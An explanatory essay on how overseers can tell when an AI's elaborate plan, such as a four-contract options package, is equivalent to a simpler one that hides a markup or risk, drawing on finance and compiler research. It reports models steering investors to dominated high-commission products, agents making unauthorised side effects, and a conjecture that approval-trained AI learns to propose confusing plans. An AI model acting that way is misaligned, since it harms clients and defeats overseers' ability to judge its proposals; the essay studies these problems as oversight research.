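# Detecting when an AI's elaborate plan is equivalent to a simpler one

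## What does it mean for an elaborate plan to be equivalent to a simpler one?

AI systems now draft investment plans, software changes and office procedures that someone has to approve before they take effect. Some of these plans are longer than they need to be. A plan with many steps is equivalent to a simpler one if both lead to the same outcomes whatever happens, and the extra steps can hide a charge or a risk that would be obvious in the simple version. The overseer, meaning the person, institution or AI system that approves or rejects the plan, usually sees only the elaborate version. Whether overseers can notice the simple plan inside it is a narrow question within scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the work in question. Tax courts, bank examiners and compiler engineers faced the same question before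 AI, when they had to decide whether two differently built things were equivalent.

The volume of an AI's output makes the overseer's job harder. Coding agents already write code faster than people can review it, as *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) notes. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that agents' fixes for a standard set of real software bugs were consistently longer than the reference fixes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to this much output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action of a long-running agent, and advises them to step in according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. That advice assumes the overseer can tell how risky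 an action is, which a disguised plan prevents.

Finance is a convenient place to study the problem because a contract's outcomes are sums of money. AI financial advice is also common. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of American and British adults report using language models for financial guidance. The advice collected from GPT-5.2 for the paper was mostly sober, covering diversified funds and savings buffers, so the adviser described next is hypothetical. Banks do, however, sell products built from similar parts.

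### Four contracts that amount to two

An AI adviser has a client pay 100 for a one-year package of four contracts tied to a share index, which now stands at 100. The client buys the index, buys a put on it with a strike of 110, sells a call with a strike of 110, and sells a put with a strike of 80. A put is the right to sell the index at a fixed price, called the strike, and a call is the right to buy it at the strike. The seller of an option is paid at the start and owes the owner money if the right turns out to be worth using. If S is the index value at the end of the year, a put with strike K pays its owner K − S when S is below K, a call pays S − K when S is above K, and otherwise each pays nothing.

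| Contract | S = 60 | S = 100 | S = 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, bought | 60 | 100 | 130 |
| Put, strike 110, bought | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Call, strike 110, sold | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| *Subtotal* | *110* | *110* | *110* |
| Put, strike 80, sold | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total payoff** | **90** | **110** | **110** |

The subtotal is 110 in every column, and it would be 110 for any other value of S. When the index ends below 110, the bought put makes up the difference and the call is worthless. When the index ends above 110, the put is worthless and the client pays the excess to the call's owner. This part of the package therefore pays a certain 110 in a year, just as a deposit would. The whole package is equivalent to that deposit and one sold put, with a payoff of 110 − max(80 − S, 0).

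The identity at work here is put–call parity. In the form that Knoll (2008), in *The Ancient Roots of Modern Financial Innovation*, sets out, with today's prices on both sides and no dividends,

PV(E) = share + put − call

where both options have strike E and the same end date, and PV(E) is the price today of a bond that pays E on that date. The proof runs through arbitrage, riskless profit from a difference in prices. Take a share at $80, a put at $25 and a call at $15, both with a strike of $100. Buying the share and the put and selling the call costs $90 and returns $100 for certain. If a bond that pays $100 on the same day cost $92, a trader could borrow at that price, assemble the package for $90 and pocket $2. If the bond cost $88, the trader would do the reverse. So the bond has to cost $90. Nobody needs a forecast of the share price for this, or a theory of how investors feel about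 risk. Merton (1973), in *Theory of Rational Option Pricing*, derived a set of restrictions on option prices from the bare assumption that investors prefer more to less.

People exploited the identity long before anyone wrote it down. Knoll repeats a textbook legend about Russell Sage, a nineteenth-century businessman who wanted to lend at a rate that state usury laws forbade. Sage bought shares and a put from the borrower and sold the borrower a call, the three contracts behind the subtotal in the table. The fictitious option prices set the interest rate. Bank examiners reportedly let the arrangement pass because they could not work out that it was a loan. *Put-call parity, the triple contract, and approaches to usury in medieval contracting* (Wilson and Kim, 2015) traces an intuitive grasp of parity back to medieval merchants and clerics. The merchants' "triple contract" combined a partnership,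 a sale and an insurance policy, each lawful under Church law, into a loan at interest.

With interest at 5% and no dividends, 110 in a year is worth 110 ÷ 1.05 = 104.76 today. Assume the strike-80 put costs 8.00 in the market. The client has sold that put, so the package is worth 104.76 − 8.00 = 96.76, and the client paid 100. The remaining 3.24 is the markup, the price of a product minus the fair value of what it pays. Spread evenly over four contracts, the markup is about 0.81 each, and the bill looks unremarkable. The client pays 100.81 for an index that stands at 100, receives 7.19 for a put worth 8.00, and loses a similar amount on each of the strike-110 options.

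Rent is what the proposer or a third party gains from a plan beyond what they would have gained from the simpler alternative. If the adviser keeps the markup and would have earned nothing by recommending a deposit and a sold put, the rent is the full 3.24. If the adviser would have charged an open fee of 1.00 for the simple version, the rent is 2.24.

The package also carries a hidden risk, a possible loss that is clear from the simple description but obscured by the elaborate one. The client loses money whenever the index ends below 70, and if the index ends at zero, the payoff is 30. Someone reading the contract list could easily miss this because it includes a bought put with a strike of 110, which by itself would insure the client against any fall. The sold put removes that protection below 80, where the client loses a point for each further point the index falls.

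### What "the same" can mean

Two plans are equivalent, relative to a stated list of outcomes, when they give the same listed outcomes in every possible circumstance. If the only outcome on the list is money at the end of the year, the four-contract package is equivalent to a deposit of 104.76 plus a sold put. It is not equivalent to the deposit alone, although a test that used only index values of 80 and above would show no difference. An index value of 60 is a counterexample, meaning a circumstance in which two supposedly equivalent plans give different outcomes. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim of equivalence, but agreement in a set of test cases proves the claim only if it guarantees agreement in all the others.

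A tiny change can break exact equivalence. If the call's strike moves from 110 to 110.01, the index, put and call no longer make a perfect deposit, though no client would care. Computer scientists have the same problem when they compare systems with random behaviour. *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting* (2025) describes one of their solutions, which is to measure the distance between two behaviours and treat a distance of zero as equivalence. But if small differences are tolerated, they can add up. *A Modal Characterization of Alternating Approximate Bisimilarity* (2012) points out that one formal version of approximate equivalence is not always transitive, so A can be close to B, and B close to C, while A is not close to C. In the case of the client's bill, an overseer who tolerates an error of 1.00 per contract would pass all four prices and leave the client 3.24 short.

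Dominance is a different relation, and often the one that matters to the client. A plan is dominated when it is no better than an available alternative in any circumstance and worse in at least one. A client with 100 could sell the strike-80 put in the market for 8.00 and deposit the resulting 108.00, which grows to 113.40. After paying whatever is owed on the put, this client has 3.40 more than the package pays at every value of the index, so the package is dominated. A plain deposit of 100 does not dominate the package, because it returns 105, which is more than the package pays when the index ends below 75 but less when it ends above 75. An overseer who compares the package only with a deposit will see extra return in exchange for extra risk, which a sensible client might want, and will miss the rent.

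Under that definition, the better alternative must be available to the client. A client who cannot sell puts at the market price has no 113.40 to compare with, and for that client the package may be an expensive way to get something otherwise out of reach. "Dominated" is also used more loosely. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) built a test in which an AI adviser earns its highest commission on a product they call strictly dominated for the investor, because it has the lowest expected return and the highest volatility. Such a product can still come out ahead in a lucky year, so it need not be worse in every circumstance. The result is still relevant because each of the four models in the study sometimes recommended the bad product without being told to deceive. The researchers deliberately kept equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, so their data don't show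 how often this happens.

Finally, two plans can reach the same goal but differ in their side effects. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a user who wants a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent satisfies the request by emptying the source file after the merge, though the user never asked for that file to be changed. On 150 such tasks, frontier agents reached the goal 95% of the time on average, but only 37% of the time without the harmful side effect. That gap overstates the everyday danger because the researchers kept only tasks on which an earlier agent had already caused the harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 201 more ordinary tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also made a change the user had not authorised, or 4.1% when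 the deliberately ambiguous requests are excluded.

### The verdict depends on the list of outcomes

Both of those benchmarks had to specify what the user wanted done and what else must stay untouched. A check on the goal alone would have counted the clean run and the harmful run as equivalent. The same problem arises with compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, even when the equivalence is formally proved. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, by D'Silva, Payer and Song, describes a function that uses a secret key and then overwrites it with zero. Nothing reads the key after that, so a standard optimisation deletes the overwriting step. Computer scientists have proved this optimisation correct, and the function does still compute the same result, but the key stays in memory, where an attacker may find it. D'Silva and colleagues attribute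 this to the proofs, which model the state of the program but not the state of the underlying machine.

The missing item on the list in that case is information, but it can also be control. Knoll describes how a landowner in medieval England raised money by transferring land to a financier, with the right to reclaim it by repaying on a fixed day. By parity, the payments match those of a loan secured only by the land. But an ordinary lender had to sue a borrower who defaulted, while this financier kept the land, and he sometimes caused the default by making himself hard to find on the day. The English Chancery Court eventually gave landowners a right to redeem late, and the modern mortgage grew out of that right.

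The client's package has a similar weak point. Three of its contracts are equivalent to a deposit only if whoever sold the strike-110 put pays. If the index ends at 60 and that seller has gone bankrupt, the client holds an index worth 60, owes 20 on the other put, and finishes with 40 instead of 90. A real deposit depends instead on a bank's solvency, which is a different risk and may be better or worse. The two also differ in how they can be reversed. A client who wants out after six months can close a deposit in one step, perhaps with a penalty, but closing the package takes four trades at whatever prices a dealer then offers. Researchers on AI agents have studied reversibility separately for some years. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites research on penalising agents for making states of the world unreachable and on training them to recognise irreversible actions.

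Sometimes the form of a plan is itself an outcome. In a *murabaha* home purchase, a bank buys the house and resells it to the client at a higher price, payable in instalments, so that an observant Muslim can avoid paying interest. Knoll shows that the cash flows are those of a loan. The extra sale is therefore redundant to a buyer who cares only about money, but it is the reason for the whole arrangement if the buyer cares about religious permission. Some Muslim critics nevertheless regard the arrangement as a loan in disguise. Form can also matter legally. Knoll's earlier *Regulatory Arbitrage Using Put-Call Parity* (2005) observes that any position in a bond, a share, a put and a call can be built in at least two ways, and that the law may treat the versions differently.

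Equivalence is still not a matter of taste, but the overseer has to fix the list before comparing the plans. If the list is too short, the overseer approves the program that leaks the key. If the proposer can add items afterwards, it can make any plan count as different from the simpler one, just as four contracts will always differ from a deposit in some respect, such as "flexibility".

### Extra steps that do nothing, help or hide

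Much needless complexity arises without any bad intent. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that models repeatedly write more code than the task needs. It suggests training as a plausible cause, since the reward models that stand in for human judgement tend to favour longer answers, but nobody has yet tested that explanation directly on code quality. Complexity also depends on how people arrange the models. Ashrafi (2026), in *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran two older GPT-4o models on 164 programming problems, in six set-ups that gave the models roles such as analyst, coder and tester. Three set-ups produced code 50–130% more complex than the other three and were no more accurate. If reading time counts as an outcome, those three look dominated, at least on average. Much of the excess also seems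 easy to remove. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, agents that received a short automatic report on the complexity of their own code simplified it with no loss of correctness.

An overseer who concluded from this that redundant-looking steps should be removed would delete the line that erases the key. Cryptographers often deliberately write code that looks wasteful, such as code that does the same amount of work whatever the secret is, so that nobody can infer the secret from the running time. *Breaking Bad* (2024) found that compilers had put secret-dependent shortcuts back into five of eight libraries of such code, one of which had source code formally verified to be free of them.

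Length is therefore poor evidence of concealment, and so is apparent redundancy. A better test is to remove or replace a step and see which outcomes change, and for whom. Removing the key-scrubbing benefits an attacker. Replacing the index, the bought put and the sold call with a deposit leaves the client's payoff unchanged at every index value, but the adviser loses three of the four places where the markup was charged.

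### Finding the simple plan, proving the match, pricing the gap

Running that test on a real proposal involves three tasks, and an overseer can succeed at one and fail at the next.

The proposal does not contain the simpler plan, so someone first has to think of it. The grouping that reveals the deposit is only one of several. An adviser could truthfully present the same package as two familiar strategies that look nothing like a deposit: a "covered call" (the index with a call sold against it) and a "put spread" (one put bought, a lower one sold).

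The overseer then has to show that the two plans match. This is easy here because the payoff is made of straight lines that bend only at 80 and 110. If the plans agree at index values of 0, 80, 110 and any one value above 110, they agree at every other value too. Most plans don't have such a simple structure, though software can sometimes prove the match when the plan is a computer program.

An overseer can use parity to work out what the package is equivalent to without forecasting the index, but calculating the markup also requires knowing what the sold put is worth. On the figures above, the markup equals the put's price minus 4.76. The assumed price of 8.00 is high. In the standard option-pricing model, it implies annual volatility of about 50%, far more than a broad share index has in a calm year. If the put is worth 4.76, there is no markup, and if it is worth less, the client is getting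 a bargain. An overseer who understands all four contracts but relies on the adviser for the put's price therefore lets the adviser decide how large the markup appears to be.

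## Why would an elaborate plan hide a charge or a risk?

A seller who hides a charge risks a rival pointing it out, offering the same thing for less and taking the customer. And if buyers all assume that a price they can't see is high, any seller with a reasonable price has a motive to show it. Economists have offered several explanations for why hidden charges persist anyway, but some apply only if the seller profits from the client's confusion, which may or may not be true of an AI adviser.

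### Charges that informed buyers avoid

Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, consider buyers who do not think about extra charges when they choose a product. In their example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply, and each guest also spends $20 on extras such as parking and telephone calls, which they assume cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the hotel's total income from each guest down to $100, so it advertises the room at $80.

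Suppose one hotel charges $80 for a room and overcharges for extras, while a rival charges $100 with extras included and warns travellers about the first hotel. Travellers who believe the warning still book the $80 room, but they avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi. That inconvenience is worth $10 to them, so they effectively get a $100 room for $90. The warning costs the first hotel money and wins the rival no guests. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing": a customer who learns about the hidden charge becomes less profitable for every seller, so no seller has a reason to reveal it.

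Hiding pays only if enough buyers are unaware. Let α be their share, p̄ the most that a hotel can charge for extras, and e the cost of avoiding them. A hotel that hides the charge and sets it at p̄ collects it only from unaware guests, and earns αp̄ per guest. A hotel that shows the charge can set it no higher than e, or guests will avoid the extras, but then everyone pays. Hiding is therefore more profitable when

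α > e / p̄

which in the example means more than half of the guests. If 60% are unaware, competition brings the room down to $88. Unaware guests then pay $108 in all, while informed guests bear a cost of $98, including the inconvenience. If only 40% are unaware, hotels openly charge $10 for extras and $90 for the room, and everybody pays $100.

The markup in the four-contract package is different because a client who buys the package cannot avoid it. Gabaix and Laibson find that sellers also hide unavoidable charges whenever some buyers would miss them even after a warning. But under strong competition, sellers cut the visible price by the full amount of the hidden charge, so nobody overpays in total. An unavoidable charge leaves buyers worse off only if something weakens the competition.

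### Complexity that weakens competition

*Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) argues that sellers can do this themselves by making prices hard to compare. *A More General Model of Price Complexity* (Chioveanu, 2019) generalizes this model. In it, several sellers offer an identical product, and each chooses a price and either a simple or a complex way of presenting it. Expert buyers compare all the offers and take the cheapest, while confused buyers pick a seller at random. Each seller who switches to a complex price raises the share of confused buyers across the market.

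A complex price can help a seller who charges more than a rival and hurt one who charges less. Suppose two sellers offer a product that costs nothing to make, and buyers will pay up to $100. If one seller's price is complex, 30% of buyers can't tell which offer is cheaper, and half of those choose the more expensive one. The first seller charges $60 and states the price simply. If the second seller charges $100 and also states it simply, nobody buys from the second seller. If the second seller makes the $100 price complex, 15% of buyers choose it, and the seller earns $15 for every buyer in the market. If the second seller charges $59 instead, a simple price attracts every buyer and earns $59 per buyer, while a complex price loses 15% of buyers to the rival and earns about $50 for every buyer in the market.

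Sellers therefore use complexity when their prices are high and clarity when they are low. The sellers in the example would not keep those prices, since each would react to the other. In the model's equilibrium, they vary price and complexity unpredictably, and all of them profit even though their products are identical.

In Carlin's model, sellers respond to competition with more complexity, because a seller with many rivals is seldom the cheapest and depends more on confused buyers. Chioveanu finds that the harm depends on how confusion builds up. If each further complex price confuses fewer additional people because buyers get used to jargon, the industry's profits in a large market approach their maximum. If each confuses more people than the last, profits approach zero, even though nearly every seller uses complex prices. In the two-seller version, teaching buyers lowers prices without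 making them simpler. An overseer therefore can't infer the size of an overcharge from the amount of complexity.

Beckett (2024), in *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets*, tested similar markets for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, with volunteers buying and selling identical goods. Sellers who could split a price into up to 16 parts asked for over 60% more, on average, than sellers limited to a single number. In a further experiment, raising the number of sellers from two to four cut the difference from 64% to 36%, so competition helped more there than Carlin's model would suggest.

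### What European banks sold to households

Banks sell the public "structured products", investments whose payoff follows a fixed formula tied to something like a share index. Célérier and Vallée (2016), in *Catering to investors through product complexity*, measured the complexity of about 55,000 such formulas, from products sold in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010. They used a program to count three things in a standardised English description of each formula: features such as a cap or an early-termination rule, conditional words such as "if" and "otherwise", and characters.

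The French bank Crédit Agricole offered one of the products, Fixeo, in 2010. It had three features. If the Euro Stoxx 50 share index stood at or above its starting level after 18 months, the product would end and pay 112% of the investment. Otherwise it would run for three years and pay 124% if the index had recovered to its starting level by then, or 100% if the index stood at 60% or more of that level. If the index stood below 60%, the investor would lose the same percentage as the index had fallen from its starting level.

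The best-case return is 8% a year, which Célérier and Vallée call the headline rate. Like the client with four contracts, a Fixeo buyer has in effect sold a put, and the payment for taking on that risk helps fund the 8%. A bank can raise the headline rate by adding a feature that makes the best case less likely or the worst case worse. Célérier and Vallée argue that banks do this because many buyers give too much weight to a rate that stands out from ordinary interest and too little to the conditions attached to it.

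The data fit that account. Among products with a fixed coupon, headline rates averaged 8.2%, compared with 3.7% for a five-year benchmark interest rate. The headline rate was 0.29 percentage points higher for each additional feature, after controlling for bank, country, year and product type. When the benchmark fell by one percentage point, the headline rate fell by only about a third of a point. More complex products were also more likely to expose the buyer to a complete loss.

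Célérier and Vallée estimated the hidden markups on 141 products tied to the Euro Stoxx 50. The average was 0.76% a year, and each additional feature added 0.34 percentage points a year, or 1.7 points over a five-year product. Disclosed fees did not rise with complexity. That difference is the study's best evidence that complexity helped to hide a charge, but it depends on a small sample from two months and on a model for valuing the options inside each product.

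The later returns support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Each additional feature was associated with a yearly return 0.40 percentage points lower according to the paper's regression table, or 0.58 points lower according to its text. The products with known results earned an average of 2% a year, 1.7 points less than a risk-free investment. But Célérier and Vallée had results for only about half of the relevant products, and the period includes the 2008 crash, so some of the shortfall may be due to bad luck.

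### Two listed options against one note

Vokata's study *Engineering Lemons* answers, for a large group of products, the objection that buyers value something the pricing model leaves out. The study, which she submitted to the US brokerage regulator in a comment on *Regulatory Notice 22-08* (Vokata, 2022), covers over 28,000 "yield enhancement products" issued in the US from 2006 to 2015. Each combines a bond paying a high coupon with a sold put, so the buyer gets a fixed income but can lose principal if a share or index falls far enough. Vokata estimates that a product that cost $1,000 was worth $964 on average. Because the products are short-lived, the hidden charge comes to 6–7% a year, which is often more than the product could be expected to earn before charges.

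Vokata then asks whether an investor could have done better in every circumstance with a deposit and at most two exchange-listed puts. She takes puts on the same share that expire just before the product matures, and picks the two highest strikes below the level at which the product starts to lose principal. She sells puts at the higher strike and buys slightly fewer at the lower one, in quantities that keep the portfolio's repayment at least as high as the product's. The income from the options, plus interest on the deposit, is the portfolio's coupon. If that coupon is higher than the product's, the product is dominated.

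Her main example is a three-month note from 2011 linked to JPMorgan Chase shares, which then traded at $28.38. The note paid an 11.5% annual coupon. It repaid the principal in full unless the share both fell below 75% of its starting price, or about $21.29, on any day and ended below its starting price. In that case the investor received only the value of the share. In Vokata's portfolio, for every $28.38 invested, the investor sells 8.38 puts with a $21 strike at $0.82 each and buys 7.38 puts with a $20 strike at $0.69 each.

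| | Note | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed income over the term | $0.82 | $1.78 |
| *Repayment if the share ends at:* | | |
| $30 | $28.38 | $28.38 |
| $25, after a dip below $21.29 | $25.00 | $28.38 |
| $21 | $21.00 | $28.38 |
| $18 | $18.00 | $18.00 |

At $18 the investor owes 8.38 × $3 = $25.14 on the puts sold and receives 7.38 × $2 = $14.76 on the puts bought. That leaves $18.00 of the deposit, exactly what the note repays. The portfolio repays at least as much as the note in every row and brings in more than twice the income. Its annualized coupon is 26.7%.

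Vokata could approximate 17,000 products in this way and found 30–45% of them dominated, depending on how she treated interest and expiry dates. These figures allow for the gap between buying and selling prices. The match is close but imperfect, because a share could be below the strike when the options expire and recover before the product matures. Most buyers also seem to have been able to afford the alternative, since the smallest possible option position averaged $6,423 and the median investment in these products was about $25,000.

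The method uses prices at which anyone could trade, so it needs no theory of what an option is worth. An overseer who applied it to the four-contract package would not have to take the adviser's word for the price of the sold put.

Telling buyers about the markup did much less. In 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, made issuers publish their own estimate of what each product was worth. The estimates were accurate, averaging 96.92% of the price, compared with 96.78% in Vokata's calculation. Annual fees fell by 0.36 percentage points over the following year, but the drop was not statistically significant, and fees had been falling since 2011. The most expensive issuers did not cut their fees more than the others, and average sales per product rose. A modest benefit might not show up in this before-and-after comparison, but disclosure did not drive the expensive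 products out of the market.

### The better bond next to the worse one

Advisers can also steer a client towards a strictly worse product without making the product complicated. Egan (2014), in *Brokers vs. Retail Investors*, describes two one-year bonds that JPMorgan issued on 30 June 2008, both tied to Microsoft shares. They cost the same and repaid principal on the same terms, but one paid 11.25% interest and the other 9%. Investors bought more than ten times as much of the 9% bond. JPMorgan paid brokers a 3.09% commission for selling the 9% bond and 2.15% for selling the better one.

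Egan found over 100 cases of this kind among US bonds issued from 2008 to 2012. When both bonds were on sale, investors as a group bought 16% more of the worse one, and brokers earned 1.12 percentage points more for selling it. The published paper, *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (Egan, 2019), reports that the broker's fee for the worse bond was typically twice the fee for the better one.

Anybody who saw the two Microsoft bonds side by side would choose the better one. The banks could have made the comparison harder by changing the share or the trigger price, but Egan notes that they often didn't. The broker decided what the client saw. An overseer who examined only the 9% bond, however thoroughly, would find nothing wrong with its terms and approve the worse investment.

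### Complexity that buyers can use

Some complicated products meet a real need. A saver who is afraid of losing money may avoid shares altogether, but might accept a product that guarantees the principal and adds part of the market's gains. Célérier and Vallée describe one, Jayanne 4, which Crédit Agricole sold in 2007. Its formula involved four share indices, yearly bonuses and half-yearly averages, but it guaranteed the full principal after eight years. It raised more than €2 billion and paid 116% of the principal, a modest return of about 1.8% a year, but buyers had protection through a market crash. Vokata cautions that her fee estimates do not extend to such products, which she expects to be much cheaper per year because they last longer.

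Investors may also be unable to build an alternative themselves. Célérier and Vallée note that trading options directly requires a special account, and that European regulators restrict it for ordinary investors. But they doubt that unmet needs explain most of the complexity. Savings banks, whose customers mostly have low or middle incomes, sold more complex products than commercial banks did. If products were complex because customers needed them to be, savings bank customers would have to need more complex products than commercial bank customers do.

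Returns also depend on who buys the product and from whom. *Product Complexity, Investor Experience, and Returns* (De Genaro, Liberti and colleagues, 2024) used Brazilian regulatory records on 43,223 products and 150,942 investors from 2016 to 2019. Complex products earned 3.5% less than simple ones on average, after allowing for the issuer, seller, date and underlying asset. In a simpler comparison, investors with no experience of shares or derivatives earned 2.6 percentage points a year less on complex products than on simple ones. For experienced investors, the difference was 5.86 points more favourable to complex products, so they earned more on complex products than on simple ones. They were on average less wealthy and less likely to have a degree than the inexperienced investors, so money and schooling are unlikely to explain their success.

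De Genaro and colleagues attribute part of it to independent brokers, who offer products from several banks and screen out poor ones. The shortfall on complex products was concentrated in those that banks sold directly. This pattern suggests that a second party without a stake in one bank's products is useful, though returns over four years can't show whether the prices were fair at the start. Only experienced investors earned extra on complex products bought through independent brokers, so the help was useful mainly to people who knew to look for it.

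*Strategic complexity in disclosure* models company managers who publish complicated reports when results are very good as well as when they are very bad, because the extra detail can inform investors or confuse them.

### An adviser without a commission

An AI adviser has the same conflict of interest as the broker if a bank runs it or if its operator earns money on each sale, and the models that Merrill and Srivastava tested sometimes acted on that conflict. Even if the AI ignored the commission, the operator could leave the better product off the list from which the AI chooses, as with the Microsoft bonds.

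An AI with no stake in the sale could help buyers a lot, because it loses nothing by explaining a charge. The curse of debiasing applies to sellers, who lose money when a customer learns to avoid the charge. If confused buyers in Carlin's model could ask an independent adviser which offer was cheapest, sellers would gain much less from complex pricing.

Some problems would remain without the commission, though. If an impartial AI recommends one of Vokata's dominated notes, the client still pays the bank's markup. Finding the better alternative also takes work. Egan estimates that aligning brokers' incentives with their clients' would raise risk-adjusted returns by 0.80 percentage points, but clients would still have to search, which is the larger obstacle in his model. An AI may search faster than a broker, but it can search only the products it has access to.

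Even without a commission or any intent to exploit the client, an AI may learn in training to favor high headline rates. If developers reward it for advice that people approve of, and those people respond to a headline rate as Célérier and Vallée's buyers seem to, the AI will learn to propose the 8% product. The structured products in their sample lasted 4.2 years on average, so people would approve of the advice long before the loss. This is a conjecture about AI advisers, but it assumes only that the people who rate the advice make the same mistake as the people who bought the products.

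For a plan to be confusing on purpose, someone has to gain when the overseer can't compare it with a simpler one. An AI trained to get its plans approved could gain without any money changing hands, if overseers tend to approve what they can't follow. The overseer can weaken that incentive by treating an unexplained step as harmful until the proposer shows otherwise, just as suspicious buyers assume that a hidden price is high. However, the overseer will then also delay or reject plans whose extra steps are useful but hard to explain.

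## How often do buyers miss the better simple option?

*Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) studied buyers who were offered the better option, whereas Vokata's investors had to think of a better portfolio themselves. A large American company let its employees choose among 48 health plans that differed only in price and in how they split medical bills between the employee and the insurer. Many of the plans were dominated, meaning that they cost more than another plan on the menu and could never save the employee enough on medical bills to make up the difference. Of the 23,894 employees in the study, 61% chose a dominated plan.

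### Paying $528 to save at most $250

In one comparison, employees could pay $528 a year more in premiums for a plan that would save them at most $250 in medical costs. Choosing that plan left them $528 worse off if they stayed healthy, $278 worse off if they fell seriously ill, and somewhere in between if they had moderate medical bills.

Researchers usually find it hard to call an insurance choice a mistake, because they can't see how ill the buyer expected to be or how much the buyer feared a large bill. Neither matters here, because even an employee certain of a long hospital stay should have taken the cheaper plan. A worker with no savings might prefer steady payroll deductions to a sudden bill, so the timing of payments would also count as an outcome, but that worker would pay at least $278 a year for the convenience.

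The menu was unusually long, but many employers offer dominated plans. In *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor used a survey of American employers to examine firms that offered one plan with a high deductible and one with a lower deductible. The deductible is what a patient pays for care in a year before the insurer starts to contribute. At 65% of these firms, the most an employee could spend in a year was lower under the high-deductible plan. At roughly half of these firms, the high-deductible plan dominated the other. These figures describe what firms offer, not what employees choose, but an employee who always takes the lower deductible to be safe will often get the worse plan.

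### A shorter menu or a clearer one

Bhargava and colleagues asked people to make hypothetical choices from menus with far fewer than 48 plans, but the shorter menus helped little. In another experiment, they explained what the plans would mean for the buyer's costs, and the share of people choosing a dominated plan fell from 48% to 18%.

Buyers therefore went wrong mostly because the plans were hard to evaluate, and much less because there were many of them. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that people relied on naive ideas about risk and price instead of comparing what the plans were worth. This suggests that limiting an AI to two or three proposals will do little to help an overseer if each is still as hard to evaluate. It would help more to require the AI to list each proposal's outcome in each circumstance, as in the payoff table for the four contracts.

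Someone has to prepare that statement, though. The researchers who prepared it in the experiment already knew which plans were dominated and, unlike an adviser who keeps the markup, had nothing to gain from hiding it. An opponent of the adviser would have a motive to prepare it. This is part of the appeal of debate, in which two AIs argue opposing sides before a weaker human or AI judge. Even with honest help, nearly one person in five still chose a dominated plan, although people have little reason to concentrate on a hypothetical choice.

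### Expecting more than the formula can pay

The health plans were all of one kind, but many people also have to compare a complicated product with a plain one, such as a structured deposit with an ordinary savings account. A structured deposit is a structured product that always returns the saver's money in full. Hunt, Stewart and Zaliauskas (2015), in *Two plus two makes five?*, surveyed 384 British investors about such deposits for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. About 85% said they had held a structured product before.

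Each investor assessed up to three of five invented deposits, all lasting five years and tied to the FTSE 100, an index of large companies listed in London. The simplest paid half of any rise in the index. The most complicated added up ten half-yearly changes in the index, each limited to 7% up or down, and paid the total if it was above zero. Hunt and colleagues gave all five roughly the same built-in charge, which the technical appendix to *Two plus two makes five?* (2015) puts at 7.5%, or about 1.5% a year.

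An investor might expect a high return from such a deposit just because they are optimistic about shares. To separate optimism from confusion, Hunt and colleagues also asked the investors where they expected the index to stand in one, two and five years. They then calculated what the deposits would return if each investor's forecast was right. On average, these forecasts implied a return of 2.29% a year, but the investors expected 4.15%. About 70% of them overestimated the return on every deposit they saw, and only 1.6% overestimated none.

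A rough calculation for the simplest deposit shows the size of the error. The index was at about 6,500, and the average forecast for five years ahead was 7,487, a rise of about 15%. Half of that is 7.6% over five years, or 1.5% a year. The guarantee raises the expected return somewhat, because the saver gets zero instead of a loss if the index falls, but it does not bring it near the 4% or more that investors expected on average from each of the five deposits.

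Most of the investors understood the rules. When Hunt and colleagues gave them an index value and asked what a deposit would pay, between 65% and 80% answered each question correctly, except for a calculation on the most complicated deposit, where they did no better than chance. So people who could apply the formula to a single case did not work out what it implied across all the cases they thought likely. Experience did not help either. Investors who had previously held structured products forecast slower growth for the index than the others did, but expected the deposits to pay just as much.

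The best ordinary savings accounts paid about 3% a year at the time, and none of the five structured deposits was likely to beat that. Yet on average, the investors would have wanted a guaranteed 3.95% to give up a structured deposit. They seem to have almost ignored the risk that it would pay little or nothing.

Hunt and colleagues then gave the investors more information and let them change their valuations. Among investors who had valued a deposit at more than their own forecasts implied, those shown its likely payouts, calculated with the regulator's model, closed about a third of the gap. Those shown only what the deposit would pay at three index values corrected their valuations less than half as much. Telling investors the built-in charge had no significant effect, and Vokata found much the same when American issuers had to publish what their notes were worth. These results are tentative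 because the task came at the end of a long survey and investors were not rewarded for accuracy. All five deposits also had the same charge, so knowing it could not help anyone choose between them.

The industry objected that the survey had no comparison group. In Structured Retail Products' *UK FCA misses chance to compare structured products to other investments*, Thomas Wulf of the European Structured Investment Products Association argued that investors might also overestimate other products, especially those without a fixed return. The survey can't rule that out. The investors overestimated even the simplest deposit, so complexity probably isn't the only cause. But if Wulf is right, an overseer has a wider problem, since people would misjudge an uncertain payoff even when nobody had tried to complicate it.

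### When the seller also makes the diagnosis

An employee comparing health plans could in principle have done the arithmetic, but a car owner whose mechanic recommends a new gearbox usually can't tell whether a cheaper repair would have been enough, even after the car runs again. Economists use the term credence goods for goods and services like this, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. The seller can cheat in three ways. Over-treatment means selling the costly remedy when the cheap one would be enough, under-treatment means selling the cheap one when it won't solve the problem, and overcharging means billing for more than the seller did. An adviser who recommends four contracts when a deposit and a sold put would be enough is over-treating the client.

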